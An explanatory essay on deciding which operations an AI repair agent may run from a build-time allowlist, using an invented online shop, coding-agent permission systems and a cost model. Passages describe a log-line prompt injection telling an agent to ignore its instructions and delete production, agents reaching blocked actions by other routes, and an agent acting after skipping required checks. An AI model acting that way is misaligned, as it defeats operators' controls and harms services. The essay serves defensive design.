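# Telling safe from unsafe operations when an AI agent's list of allowed commands is fixed at build time

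## What a fixed command list is, and what "safe" means for an operation

A repair agent is an AI agent that diagnoses and fixes faults in running software. A language model reads logs and measurements, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and issues commands such as restarting a program or undoing a settings change. Engineers used to do this work by hand or with scripts, and Google and Microsoft now run agents that do part of it. A wrong command can take down a working service, so builders limit the commands an agent may use. The simplest limit is a fixed list of permitted operations, which the builders choose before release. The agent's software refuses everything else. However, a command's safety often depends on what the system is doing when the command runs. For example, a restart that repairs a service when traffic is low can spread a failure at peak load.

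### A repair agent for an online shop

An ordinary online shop, invented here as an example, runs as a set of services: storefront, search, cart, checkout, payment and stock. Each service is a program that does one job and answers requests from the others. It runs as several identical copies, called replicas, and a load balancer spreads requests among them. Checkout depends on payment and stock, so it stalls or fails when they don't answer. When a request fails, the service that sent it usually tries again. Retries help when the fault is brief, but they add load when the other service is already overloaded.

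The shop's repair agent has six permitted operations.

| Operation | What the agent does | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Reads the records that services write as they run | Nothing to undo |
| Read metrics | Reads measurements such as load and error rate | Nothing to undo |
| Restart | Stops a replica or a whole service and starts it again | None; the agent can only try again |
| Scale | Adds or removes replicas | Scale by the same number the other way |
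| Drain traffic | Steers requests away from a replica, service or site, and later lets them return | Restore the traffic |
| Roll back configuration | Puts an earlier version of the settings in place | Put the newer settings back |

The four operations that change something are close to four of the seven actions that *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) gives an agent. The other three are restoring traffic, cutting off an unstable dependency and limiting the rate of requests. The last column of the table follows the paper's classification of the four shared actions.

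That column concerns reversibility, meaning how surely and quickly somebody can undo an action's effects. Blast radius is a separate property, the set of services that one action can affect. In production records from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that restarting one service affected a median of 8 services, with a 99th percentile of 59 and a maximum of 177. When the agent cannot tell whether to act, it can escalate by handing the decision to a human.

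### Allowlists, denylists and refusal by default

The shop agent's list is an allowlist, which means the software refuses any command that isn't on it. A denylist lists what the agent may not do, and the software allows the rest. Older documents use "whitelist" and "blacklist", but CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting* notes that the US standards institute NIST and others have since adopted the newer words. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) also describes a graylist, for items that nobody has yet judged good or bad. Software might handle such an item by asking the user or notifying an administrator, which is similar to escalation by an agent.

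The usual argument for refusal by default comes from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, and it depends on how mistakes get noticed. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody notices because work stops, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes things tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the shop's builders forget to list "scale", they find out when the first request for it is refused. If they use a denylist and forget "delete the orders database", they may find out only when the agent deletes it.

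In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci accepts that the argument for denying access by default was right for its time, but disputes how widely it applies. The argument assumes that refusal leaves the system in a safe state. That was true when the purpose of a system was to let people use information, because a user who was refused further access was no worse off than before. Software now controls things as well. Massacci's example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, where by his account the pilots tried to take back control and the flight software, acting on faulty sensor data, pushed the aircraft into a dive. A repair agent also controls things, so when its software refuses a restart that the shop needs, the checkout stays broken for customers.

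### What "fixed at build time" means

A list is fixed at build time if it ships with the agent and stays unchanged until the next release. Nobody can extend it during an outage, and it doesn't change with the state of the running system. One definition in NIST's glossary combines refusal by default with a clear and timely process for adding exceptions. A fixed list has the same default, but adding an exception requires building and shipping a new version.

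Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)*, which lets an AI system run commands on a customer's machines, comes close to having a fixed command list. It runs each permitted command as a function that Datadog wrote into the program, without opening the machine's own command shell. Datadog controls the permitted set for each version and blocks outside programs by default. Customers can narrow the list in a settings file, and Datadog can immediately switch off a single command if a security problem appears. The list can therefore shrink between releases, but adding a command that the program does not contain requires a new version.

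None of Datadog's commands writes to the file system, so the product would cover little for the shop beyond the first two rows of the table. Red Hat, whose server lets language models inspect Linux machines, found read-only access insufficient for some uses. It added an option that goes beyond a "hard-coded toolset" because, it said, troubleshooting often requires actions such as restarting a service.

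A fixed command list differs from user settings in who can change it and when. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes both. Claude Code has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only and normally runs without asking, and users cannot edit that set. They can write their own allow, ask and deny rules, and an ask or deny rule can make a command in the built-in set prompt for approval or fail. A rule that a user adds during a session applies from the agent's next tool call.

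Permissions enforced by the platform are another separate layer. The shop's cloud provider can refuse a restart if the agent's account lacks the right to perform one, even when the agent's own list allows it. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont makes the same distinction: the program itself applies the permission rules, the operating system confines shell commands and whatever they start, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. A fixed list therefore limits an agent only if the agent cannot get around it. Microsoft, reporting on a year of running its Azure SRE Agent in production, says it recently closed a gap through which the agent could still reach a blocked action by another route.

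### Operation, invocation and effect

An operation is a kind of action, such as "restart", with no target or time specified. An invocation applies an operation to a particular target at a particular time, such as "restart checkout replica 2 at 03:10 on Tuesday". The effect is whatever changes in the system as a result, and it depends on the system's state at that time, including load, spare capacity, dependencies and repairs already in progress.

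Suppose checkout has four replicas, and one has become slow but still carries a quarter of the traffic. At 03:10 each replica runs at 10 per cent of its capacity. Restarting the slow one pushes the other three to about 13 per cent for a minute, and almost no customers notice. On the evening of a sale, each replica runs at 80 per cent. The same operation on the same replica now gives the other three about 107 per cent of the load they can handle, so requests fail, callers retry, and the retries add more load.

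*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) sets out a formal model with a transition function T: S × A → S, which takes a state s and an action a and returns a new state, s′ = T(s, a). The model applies the labels "safe" and "harmful" to states rather than actions, because the same action can lead to a safe state from one starting point and a harmful one from another. A fixed command list labels the operation instead.

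Charm's *Safe Commands* lists the commands that Crush, Charm's coding agent, treats as safe to run without asking the user. The list is part of Crush's source code and describes the commands as read-only or low-risk. It includes `kill` and `killall`, which may look odd because they stop running programs. Using `kill` is low-risk when it stops a stuck test, but not when it stops a shop's payment service.

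Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for analysing hazards in complex systems, defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". Its example is an aircraft's automatic brake command, which is needed on landing but dangerous during take-off. According to the handbook, nobody can assess whether a command is unsafe without knowing the context, and engineers would never include an action that was always unsafe. Likewise, every operation on a sensible allowlist is there because it helps in some state, so the dangerous cases are mostly useful operations run in the wrong state.

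The handbook counts four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and the shop can suffer all of them:

- The agent fails to restart a payment service that has hung.
- It restarts checkout at the peak of the sale.
- It acts in the wrong order, restarting the slow replica before adding a fifth one. With the fifth in place, the remaining four would have stayed at 80 per cent.
- It drains traffic from a site and lets it return too soon.

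An allowlist can prevent the second only by removing restart altogether, and that guarantees the first.

*Engineering a Safer World*, an earlier book from the same school of safety engineering, gives the general reason, which is that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any one component. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens by studying the valve alone, but calling the valve safe means nothing without information about the plant around it. Likewise, a restart command that works every time can still be unsafe to run, depending on the state of the rest of the system.

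### Two kinds of rule

The distinction has a compact form. A rule of the first kind takes the operation as its only input:

f(operation) → allow or refuse

A fixed list is exactly this. If L is the set of listed operations, f returns "allow" for every member of L and "refuse" for everything else. It gives the same answer for the restart at 03:10 and the restart during the sale. A rule of the second kind takes more:

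f(operation, target, state) → allow, refuse or escalate

Such a rule needs a run-time check, made just before the agent carries out the invocation. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes one at Google that assesses the risk of every action an agent proposes, taking into account the time of day, current incidents and deployments in progress. For example, draining a cell, one of the units to which Google's load balancers send traffic, may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak.

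A rule that sends some operations to a person for approval can still depend on the operation alone. Microsoft's current rule, for example, lets its agent read freely, requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. Microsoft calls the rule safe but objects that it treats every change alike, and it is building a guard that scores the operation, the target and the evidence behind the action.

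An agent has only measurements of the state, and these can be old, missing or wrong, so "evidence" is a more accurate word than "state" for what such a guard receives. A rule that depends on the state is subject to every error in those measurements. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook sensor noise for a touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the lander was still above the surface.

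Builders can also combine both kinds of rule. Bindschaedler's agents can express only his seven actions, and a separate trusted program then checks each plan against dependencies computed at run time from recent traffic. Safe restart boundaries can't be fixed at deployment because feature switches and traffic shifts keep changing which services depend on which.

### Safe, authorised and harmless

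An invocation is safe, in the sense used from here on, if its expected harm is acceptable given its benefit. With o for the operation, x for the target and s for the state, the condition is

E[H | o, x, s] ≤ τ(E[B | o, x, s])

where H is the harm and B the benefit, both measured against leaving the system alone, and τ is the most harm the operators will accept for a given benefit. The benefit matters as much as the load. During the sale, a restart that merely speeds up a slow replica probably fails the test. If the same replica has begun to charge customers twice, the restart may pass, although it costs just as many failed checkouts. The *STPA Handbook* uses a stricter standard: it assumes the worst environment and sets aside how likely that is. This suits a search for behaviour that engineers should design out. An agent that has to decide during an outage needs to weigh likelihoods, since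 almost any repair goes badly in some conceivable environment.

"Authorised" means only that the agent has permission, so an authorised operation can still be unsafe. In Microsoft's report, the company's agent had to complete five checks before it shut down and released a virtual machine. Once, it lost access to the logging service after three checks and went ahead, relying on its memory of an earlier case in which the action had been safe. The action was wrong, even though the agent had every permission it needed. Conversely, clearing a full disk might rescue the shop's stock service at almost no risk, but the agent may not do it because the operation is not on its list.

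"Harmless in every state" is a much stronger property than "safe", and even reading does not quite meet it. Microsoft's agent found a credential in a customer's code and copied it into both its investigation report and its stored memory, where it added a reminder to leave the credential alone. Nobody would think to replace the secret in either place. Claude Code asks before running the process-listing command `ps`, which is otherwise harmless, in forms that could print environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. Reversible actions are not harmless in every state either because, as Bindschaedler points out, they can do damage before anyone reverses them.

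Calling an operation safe is therefore a prediction that the agent will mostly invoke it in states where the harm is acceptable. A fixed list commits its builders to that prediction until the next release. They have to decide how to specify the list and what each entry should contain besides a name. They also need to know why lists that looked sound at release later permit harmful invocations or block useful ones. When a listed operation causes an incident, they must judge whether revising the list is the right response.

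## How a list of allowed actions is specified

Builders can write a list of permitted operations as patterns that match the text of a command, as rules on the parsed command, as typed actions with limits on their arguments, or as permissions that the platform enforces outside the agent. Suppose the shop runs on Kubernetes, a system for running replicated services. An engineer restarts checkout by typing `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout`, and Kubernetes replaces the replicas a few at a time. Permission for that restart might look like this in each form.

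| Form | Permission to restart checkout |
|---|---|
| Text pattern | `Bash(kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout)` |
| Rule on the parsed command | `prefix_rule(pattern=["kubectl", "rollout", "restart", "deployment/checkout"], decision="allow")` |
| Typed action | `restart_service(service, replicas)`, where `service` must be checkout, cart or search and `replicas` must be 1 |
| Platform permission | The agent's account may `patch` the `deployments` object named `checkout` |

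The text pattern uses Claude Code's syntax. The parsed rule uses the syntax that OpenAI's *Rules* defines for Codex, another coding agent. Makers of coding agents document such lists in detail, and a repair agent that works through a shell needs the same kinds of rules.

### Patterns on the command text

A text pattern is a string, written in advance, that is compared with the text of a proposed command. In Claude Code, a rule without an asterisk matches one exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, so `Bash(kubectl rollout restart *)` would let the agent restart any service in the shop. Agentforce Vibes, a coding agent from Salesforce, uses three dots for the same purpose. Salesforce advises users to start with exact commands and warns that the dots mean "trusting all possible arguments". Some code editors, including Visual Studio Code (*Manage approvals and permissions*) and Zed (*Tool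 Permissions*), also accept regular expressions, which describe sets of strings. One expression could cover checkout and search but leave out payment.

A text pattern can restrict the operation and any target the command names, but not what the command leaves out. The restart command above does not name a cluster. The program reads that from a settings file, so the same command can restart checkout in the test environment or in production. Anthropic addresses a similar gap for Docker, a program that manages containers. Claude Code runs read-only Docker commands without asking unless a flag directs them to a different Docker service. However, its documentation calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile".

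### Rules on the parsed command

A shell accepts several commands on one line, so comparing the whole line with the list does not show which commands the line contains. Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and Agentforce Vibes therefore split the line into its parts and run it without approval only if every part qualifies.

Codex compares lists of arguments instead of text. If a line consists only of plain words joined by simple connectors, Codex splits it into separate commands, applies the rules to each, and keeps the strictest result, where "forbidden" overrides "prompt" and "prompt" overrides "allow". If the line uses more advanced shell features, Codex treats the whole script as a single command, so a rule for `kubectl` does not match it.

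A parsed rule can list alternatives at any position, such as checkout or search in the fourth position. Its writer can also attach examples that should match and examples that should not, and Codex checks them when it loads the rules. The shop's builders could add a restart of payment as an example that should not match. If somebody later changed the rule to allow that restart by mistake, the check would catch the error before the rule took effect.

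Parsing identifies where each command begins and ends, but not what its arguments mean. Codex compares only the start of the list, so a command that names payment after checkout would also match. The comparison can also fail to match harmless commands. In OpenAI's example, a request to view a proposed code change stops matching when the option naming the repository comes earlier than the rule allows.

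### Typed actions

With typed actions, the agent calls named functions instead of using a shell, and each function declares which arguments it accepts. Meesala (2026), in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, recommends this form after building a repair agent and testing it on simulated services with injected failures. He objects to a general shell tool because the model has to invent commands, so safety depends on the model choosing correctly every time. He would instead offer narrow functions, such as one that returns a service's deployments in the last N minutes.

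For changes to settings, Meesala adds a short script that checks the proposed value. It accepts 5 to 100 database connections, 1 to 4 retries, and cache entry lifetimes of 60 to 3,600 seconds. It rejects any setting it does not list. A proposal for 500 database connections therefore fails, whatever reason the agent gives.

Such a rule takes more input than the name of the operation:

g(operation, arguments) → allow or refuse

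g can distinguish restarting checkout from restarting payment, and restarting one replica from restarting four. A rule on the text of the `kubectl` restart command could not limit the number of replicas, because the command has no argument for it. However, g gives the same answer at 03:10 and during the sale, because the load is not one of its arguments. Builders could make the function look up the load before restarting anything, but that would add a run-time check.

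Rules that check a single argument are also better for blocking calls than for approving them. In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can match one argument of a tool, but an allow rule cannot. Anthropic explains that one acceptable value would not show that the whole call is safe.

Typed actions, including Bindschaedler's seven repair actions, also depend on the code behind their names. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises teams to pin tool definitions and watch for changes, because a provider can alter a tool after a team has approved it. The operation would then change while the name on the list stayed the same.

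### Permissions enforced by the platform

Engineers manage cloud systems through program libraries, command lines, infrastructure code and web portals. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues point out in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) that all four routes end in calls to the same cloud interface. A permission that the platform enforces on those calls therefore applies to every route.

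Account permissions can be too broad to allow only one action. Kubernetes, for example, has no separate permission for restarting a deployment. The restart command changes a timestamp in the deployment's description, and Kubernetes then replaces the replicas. An account that may make this edit may also change the program version or the memory limit in the same description. A typed action can allow only the restart, which is a reason to use typed actions together with account permissions. Meesala places the security boundary in the tool server, the program that offers functions to the agent. The server decides what to expose and what to refuse, and it holds the credentials. OWASP adds that credentials should be short-lived and cover only the current task.

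Coding agents have a local counterpart in the sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on the files and network addresses that a program can reach. OpenAI says the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it must ask. Slides from a UT Austin course describe permission rules as finer control on top of the sandbox, and note that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, which leaves the rules as the only layer. A sandbox could stop the shop's agent from contacting the cluster, but once it allows that connection, it does not distinguish a restart from a request for logs.

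### Commands that no rule covers

Most coding agents in late 2026 ask the developer about an unlisted command instead of simply refusing it, because a developer is usually present. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes another approach, which has been the editor's recommended default since May 2026. Listed calls run at once, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a small model, called a classifier, reviews the rest.

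| Product | What a rule matches | What happens to an unlisted command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Text with wildcards, for each part of a line | The user or a classifier decides, or the software refuses, depending on the mode |
| Codex | The start of the argument list | It runs in the sandbox, or the user or a reviewing agent decides, depending on the policy |
| Visual Studio Code | Exact commands or regular expressions | The user decides, or a model judges it first |
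| Cursor | Entries on an allowlist | It runs in the sandbox, or a classifier decides |
| Agentforce Vibes | Exact commands or commands followed by three dots | The user decides |

Products also differ in how they settle conflicts between rules. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* attaches a decision and a priority number to a tool name and the start of a command. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. If the shop's builders denied all `kubectl` commands but allowed the restart of checkout, Claude Code would refuse the restart.

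The closest match to a fixed list is a setting in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The builder names the permitted tools and selects a mode called `dontAsk`, and anything else is "denied outright instead of prompting". TanStack, which makes software libraries for developers, recommends refusal by default for untrusted or production runs. It says that asking for approval instead spares users from listing every safe command. When a repair agent runs at 03:10, nobody may be awake to approve an unlisted operation, so its builders have to choose between refusing the operation and waking an engineer.

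### Sorting operations by effect

Builders can sort operations by what they do instead of judging each command separately. In the usual scheme, which Microsoft's repair agent follows, reads run without approval, changes need a person's approval, and the software blocks deletions. Software Mansion's *Security*, a guide to coding agents, describes a common practice of allowing reads broadly and requiring approval for writes and destructive calls.

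Coding agents tend to ask before deleting files instead of blocking the deletion. Visual Studio Code requires approval for the deletion commands `rm` and `del`, and even a rule that a user sets to "false" only triggers an approval prompt. Cursor likewise stops its agent from deleting files automatically. Asking works when a developer is there to look at the file and decide. Blocking makes more sense for a repair agent that runs unattended, because nobody is there to review the deletion and a mistake may be irreversible.

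Cloud interfaces already have labels that suggest how to sort operations. Yang and colleagues describe "get" calls as retrieving data, and "post", "put" and "delete" calls as creating, updating and destroying resources. But the label on an engineer's request can be misleading. In one of their experimental tasks, changing a virtual machine from the "standard" type to the "spot" type sounded like an update but required destroying the machine and creating another. With Terraform, a tool for infrastructure code, the engineer edits a single attribute and Terraform destroys the machine. A rule that classified the engineer's edit as an update would have allowed a deletion.

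"Read-only" is easier to certify than "safe" because it does not depend on the state. In the notation of the transition function T, an action a is read-only if

T(s, a) = s for every state s

at least for the parts of the state that matter to the service. A reviewer can test this claim against the program's code by looking for any path that writes a file or sends a changing call. One such path refutes the claim. To certify a restart as safe, the reviewer would need the expected harm and benefit in every state where the agent might use it, and no amount of reading the restart program's code supplies those.

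Even showing that a command is read-only takes work. Claude Code's built-in read-only set includes `find`, which searches for files, but some of its options delete files or run other programs, so Claude Code asks for approval before using them. It also asks for approval for any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. Part of its check on the process-listing command `ps` works only from version 2.1.290 onwards, so a command that counted as read-only in one release can need approval in the next.

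Writes are harder to classify as safe or unsafe by appearance. JetBrains requires manual confirmation for potentially dangerous edits to build scripts, the files that tell a computer how to assemble a program, because saving one can cause the editor to run code. Reads can also cause problems, depending on the system's state. A resource-intensive search through the shop's logs changes no record, but during an outage it adds load to a log store that engineers need.

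### Filling the list

Runbooks, the written procedures that engineers follow for known faults, are a natural source of candidates for the list of allowed actions. If an organization's runbooks often include restarting, scaling, draining and rolling back, that is evidence that these operations are useful. But a runbook may include the instruction "restart checkout" without mentioning that an experienced engineer checks the traffic graph first.

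In a hazard review, builders look for conditions that make an allowed operation unsafe. They can go through the *STPA Handbook*'s four kinds of unsafe control action for each operation and write down when each would occur. For an operation that restarts replicas, these conditions include "at peak load" and "before adding a fifth replica". A fixed list cannot express either condition, so the builders can remove the restart, limit it to one replica at a time, or accept the remaining risk.

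Builders can test both the rules and the commands themselves. OpenAI provides a command that shows which rules match a given command line and the resulting decision, so builders can confirm that a rule covers what they meant. Salesforce advises running the commands in a development environment to catch unintended side effects. This reveals when a service fails to start again after a restart, but it is unlikely to reveal that restarting one replica overloads three others unless the builders reproduce the heavy load of a sale evening.

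Applying least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, then shortens the list. OWASP notes that a coding agent doesn't need email, payment or administrative tools, and Salesforce tells users to remove commands they no longer use. Researchers have also used software to generate rules from a written policy or the agent's task.

Users of coding agents often build their lists less deliberately, by saving approvals as they work. When a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for future sessions in the same repository. Visual Studio Code can keep such approvals after a restart. Codex may suggest a rule, which OpenAI asks users to review carefully. In each case, someone judged one run of a command in one state, but the saved rule allows the command in every later state. A build-time list can have the same problem if it includes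 a command from a runbook entry written after a single outage.

Each entry relies on assumptions about the system that were fixed at build time. Permission to restart one checkout replica at a time assumes that the others can carry its traffic, that a restart takes about a minute, that the same services still depend on checkout, and that the name "checkout" still refers to the same program. Numerical limits also rest on assumptions about capacity. Suppose the shop adopts Meesala's limit of 100 database connections per replica, and its database accepts 500. Four replicas can open up to 400. If the agent then scales checkout to six replicas, as its list permits, they can try to open 600, and the database will reject any above 500. The list doesn't prevent this because it limits the number of replicas and the connections per replica separately, without limiting the total number of connections.

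### The case for a fixed list

Defenders of fixed lists can accept all this and still prefer them, partly because the alternatives are less predictable, which matters during an outage. Cursor recommends its allowlist mode to users who want "deterministic behavior with a small set of trusted repeat actions", and concedes that its classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked, or block one the user would have allowed. An engineer who joins an incident halfway through can read a fixed list to learn what the agent may have done, but would have to check each decision a classifier made.

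Reviewers can also check every entry in a short list before release. The shop's agent has four operations that change something and six services to apply them to, and a team can discuss all 24 combinations in an afternoon. The team can keep the list in version control with the code, as Anthropic suggests for permission settings, and see who changed an entry and why. A rule that also takes load, spare capacity and current repairs as inputs has too many cases to check one by one, so its reviewers must rely on samples.

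Checking an operation against a short list takes almost no computation at run time. It requires no model call or measurement, so the list still works when an outage has taken down the monitoring. Cursor's classifier, by contrast, runs on the company's servers and may read files on the user's machine before it returns a result. A run-time check on load needs a current load figure, which is most likely to be missing during an outage.

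Security engineers value a fixed list mainly because persuasive text cannot change it. An agent reads logs, tickets and error messages, and an outsider may be able to write into any of them. Meesala imagines a log line containing a command to ignore the agent's instructions and delete the production namespace, the part of the cluster that holds the live services. He thinks cleaning the logs helps, but the stronger defence is to give the agent no tool that can delete infrastructure. Anthropic similarly says that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts, but the program around the model controls what runs.

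A fixed list also protects against an agent that has reasoned its way to an unsafe action. OpenAI observes that an agent optimised to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. It uses a separate agent to grade requests by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. A defender of fixed lists would reply that the second agent is also a model that reads text, so the first agent could persuade it, whereas a string comparison gives the same result whatever the first agent argues.

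The case for a fixed list is good, and it is strongest for operations that an agent should never perform. A repair agent never needs to delete the orders database, whatever state the system is in, so a rule that ignores the state can refuse the deletion without blocking useful work. The case is weaker for operations that are useful but dangerous in some states, because a predictable rule gives the same answer even when the operation is dangerous.

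### What a fixed list leaves uncontrolled

Checks on command text can be wrong about what the shell will do, because the checking software reproduces only some of the shell's rules for interpreting a line. Microsoft calls Visual Studio Code's automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor describes its modes, including the allowlist, in similar terms. Zed's *Sandboxing* says permission rules are of limited use when an agent tries to run a complicated script. All three companies also recommend or provide a sandbox.

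Caution about unclear commands protects the system but can block useful work. Salesforce requires manual approval for every line that passes one command's output to another, regardless of what the user's list contains. This is a small nuisance for a developer, but it amounts to a refusal for an unattended agent because nobody is there to approve the command. Much ordinary log analysis consists of such lines. Typed actions avoid the problem because there is no command line to misread.

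They do not remove the second difficulty, which is that the agent may reach the same effect through another permitted tool. Suppose the builders of the shop's agent take "restart" off the list but leave "scale". The agent can scale checkout down to zero replicas and back up to four, which restarts the whole service at once and is worse than the operation they removed. It might do this only to fix a hung service, without trying to evade the restriction. Platform permissions would not stop it, because the account is allowed to change the number of replicas, but a typed action that accepted only four or more replicas would.

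Coding agents have the same weakness with general-purpose tools. Anthropic warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool to certain sites does not prevent other network access while the agent can still use the shell. Software Mansion points out that an agent may write a script to do what a blocked program does. Builders therefore have to review what the listed operations can do together. In the shop, this means reviewing many more sequences than the 24 individual combinations.

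The effect of a list also depends on the agent's permission mode, so a reviewer cannot tell from the list alone what the agent can do. In Anthropic's toolkit, the setting that names permitted tools approves them in advance but does not forbid the others. A list that contains only "Read" confines the agent to reading in `dontAsk` mode, but the mode that bypasses permission checks approves every tool, including the shell, even with the same list. The University of Vermont notes a similar difference between layers. Users cannot override a deny rule set centrally by administrators, but they can widen the sandbox's read access, because an allow rule takes precedence there.

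Text that cannot change the list can still affect which listed operation the agent chooses. A misleading log line cannot make the shop's agent delete a namespace, but it can lead the agent to conclude that checkout has hung and needs a restart. The agent can then restart checkout on the evening of the sale, since that operation is on its list.

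## Theory: what a rule that sees only the command can decide

A list of operation names permits either every restart the agent proposes or none. A short calculation shows which is better and how much a rule could gain by taking the state into account.

### The best rule that ignores the state

Suppose that each invocation of an operation either brings a benefit B or does harm that costs H, both compared with leaving the system alone. Let p be the proportion of invocations that do harm. If the list includes the operation, the average value of an invocation is

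(1 − p)B − pH

If the list leaves the operation out, the value is 0. Including it is therefore better only when

p < B / (B + H)

When the harm from a bad restart equals the benefit from a good one, the builders should allow restarts as long as fewer than half do harm. If the harm is 30 times the benefit, the limit falls to 1 in 31, or about 3.2 per cent. Allowing a random share of restarts doesn't help. A rule that let through three in ten would have three tenths of the value of allowing them all, so either allowing all of them or allowing none is always at least as good.

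The proportion p is the share of harmful cases among the restarts that this agent proposes on this system, so it depends on the agent and the system as well as the operation. An agent that checks the traffic graph first will have a lower p than one that restarts whatever seems slow. A new model or a busier season can move p across the limit while the list stays the same.

Take 1,000 proposed restarts, of which 50 would do harm, with B = 1 and H = 30. Then p is 5 per cent, which is above the limit, so the best rule that ignores the state refuses every restart. The table compares that rule with a run-time check that stops 90 per cent of the harmful restarts and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the good ones.

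| Rule | Good restarts carried out | Harmful restarts carried out | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 950 | 50 | 950 − 1,500 = −550 |
| Never allow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run-time check | 855 | 5 | 855 − 150 = 705 |
| Perfect knowledge | 950 | 0 | 950 |

These numbers are invented, although controlled experiments have measured harm rates for real repair agents. With the invented numbers, the best fixed rule gains nothing, while a check that makes many mistakes still gains about three quarters of what perfect knowledge would.

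### Why a cleverer rule needs more information

A gate that approves or blocks each action can err by blocking a good action or by missing a harmful one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to such gates. For any rate of misses the operators will tolerate, no rule or combination of rules using the same information can reduce the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum. Better information never raises that minimum, but it doesn't always lower it.

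A rule whose only input is the word "restart" cannot distinguish good restarts from harmful ones. If it stops 90 per cent of the harmful ones, it must, on average, stop 90 per cent of the good ones too. The run-time check in the table stops only 10 per cent of the good ones because it also uses the load.

Builders can give a fixed list some of this information by splitting an entry by target. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 restarts are of search and cart, and 6 of those do harm, while the other 400 are of checkout, and 44 of those do harm. The harm rate is 1 per cent for search and cart, below the 3.2 per cent limit, and 11 per cent for checkout, above it. A list that permits restarts of search and cart but not of checkout earns 594 − 180 = 414 instead of 0, with no measurement at run time. This is the best theoretical argument for typed actions with narrow arguments. Splitting works only as far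 as the target predicts the harm, and here it leaves checkout without any restarts.

### When a fixed list is good enough

The result depends heavily on H. Keeping the other numbers in the example, the three rules earn the following.

| Cost of a harmful restart (H) | Always allow | Never allow | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 850 |
| 10 | 450 | 0 | 805 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 760 |
| 30 | −550 | 0 | 705 |
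| 100 | −4,050 | 0 | 355 |
| 200 | −9,050 | 0 | −145 |

A fixed list does better than the check when H is below about 2.1 or above 171. Below 2.1, the check loses more by stopping 95 good restarts than it saves by stopping 45 harmful ones, so the builders should include the operation. Above 171, the five harmful restarts that the check misses outweigh the 855 good ones it allows, so the builders should exclude the operation. The check has its greatest advantage when H is 19, where including the operation and excluding it are equally good.

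This fits the usual practice of allowing reads without a check and blocking deletions. Restarting, scaling, draining and rolling back mostly lie in between.

The check's error rates matter as well. With H at 30, each additional percentage point of harmful restarts that it misses costs 15, and each additional percentage point of good restarts that it stops costs 9.5. A check that misses half of the harmful restarts earns only 105. If it misses more than 57 per cent of them, the shop would do better with no restarts at all. In general, if α is the share of good invocations that a check wrongly stops and β is the share of harmful ones that it misses, the check beats both fixed choices when

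α / (1 − β) < pH / ((1 − p)B) < (1 − α) / β

The middle term is the total harm from allowing everything divided by the total benefit. In the example, it is 1,500 / 950, or about 1.6. This is well between the check's limits of 0.11 and 9, so the check outperforms the alternatives. A check that decides by tossing a coin never does, because both its limits equal 1.

A check can also lose its measurements during an outage. Suppose the load figure is missing for a fifth of the restarts, and harm is as common among these as among the rest. The check's value falls from 705 to 564 if it refuses these restarts, and to 454 if it allows them. Both are still better than 0, but a check that failed this way more often, or mainly during the most dangerous restarts, could lose its advantage.

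### Harm from actions that are safe one at a time

The calculation so far scores each restart separately, but one restart can change whether the next is safe. Suppose each of checkout's four replicas runs at 60 per cent of its capacity. If the agent restarts one, the other three run at 80 per cent and customers notice nothing. If it restarts another before the first is back, the remaining two would need to run at 120 per cent, so requests fail. Either restart would have been safe on its own.

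Let T be the transition function and G the set of acceptable states. Two actions a₁ and a₂ can each be safe in state s, so that T(s, a₁) and T(s, a₂) are both in G, even though running a₂ after a₁ leads to a state T(T(s, a₁), a₂) outside G. Limiting each invocation to one replica doesn't prevent this, because each invocation stays within the limit. A run-time check can also fail if it reads the load before either restart has taken effect, because it then reads 60 per cent both times and approves both restarts. To prevent this, the check has to count the repairs already in progress.

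The shop has 24 combinations of operation and service, so a team that wants to review sequences in advance would have 576 ordered pairs and 13,824 ordered triples to check, even without considering timing.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that the risk from agents in general comes less from single tool calls than from how the calls combine. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in the email telling colleagues about the change. The agent needs all three tools for its job, so removing one would not solve the problem.

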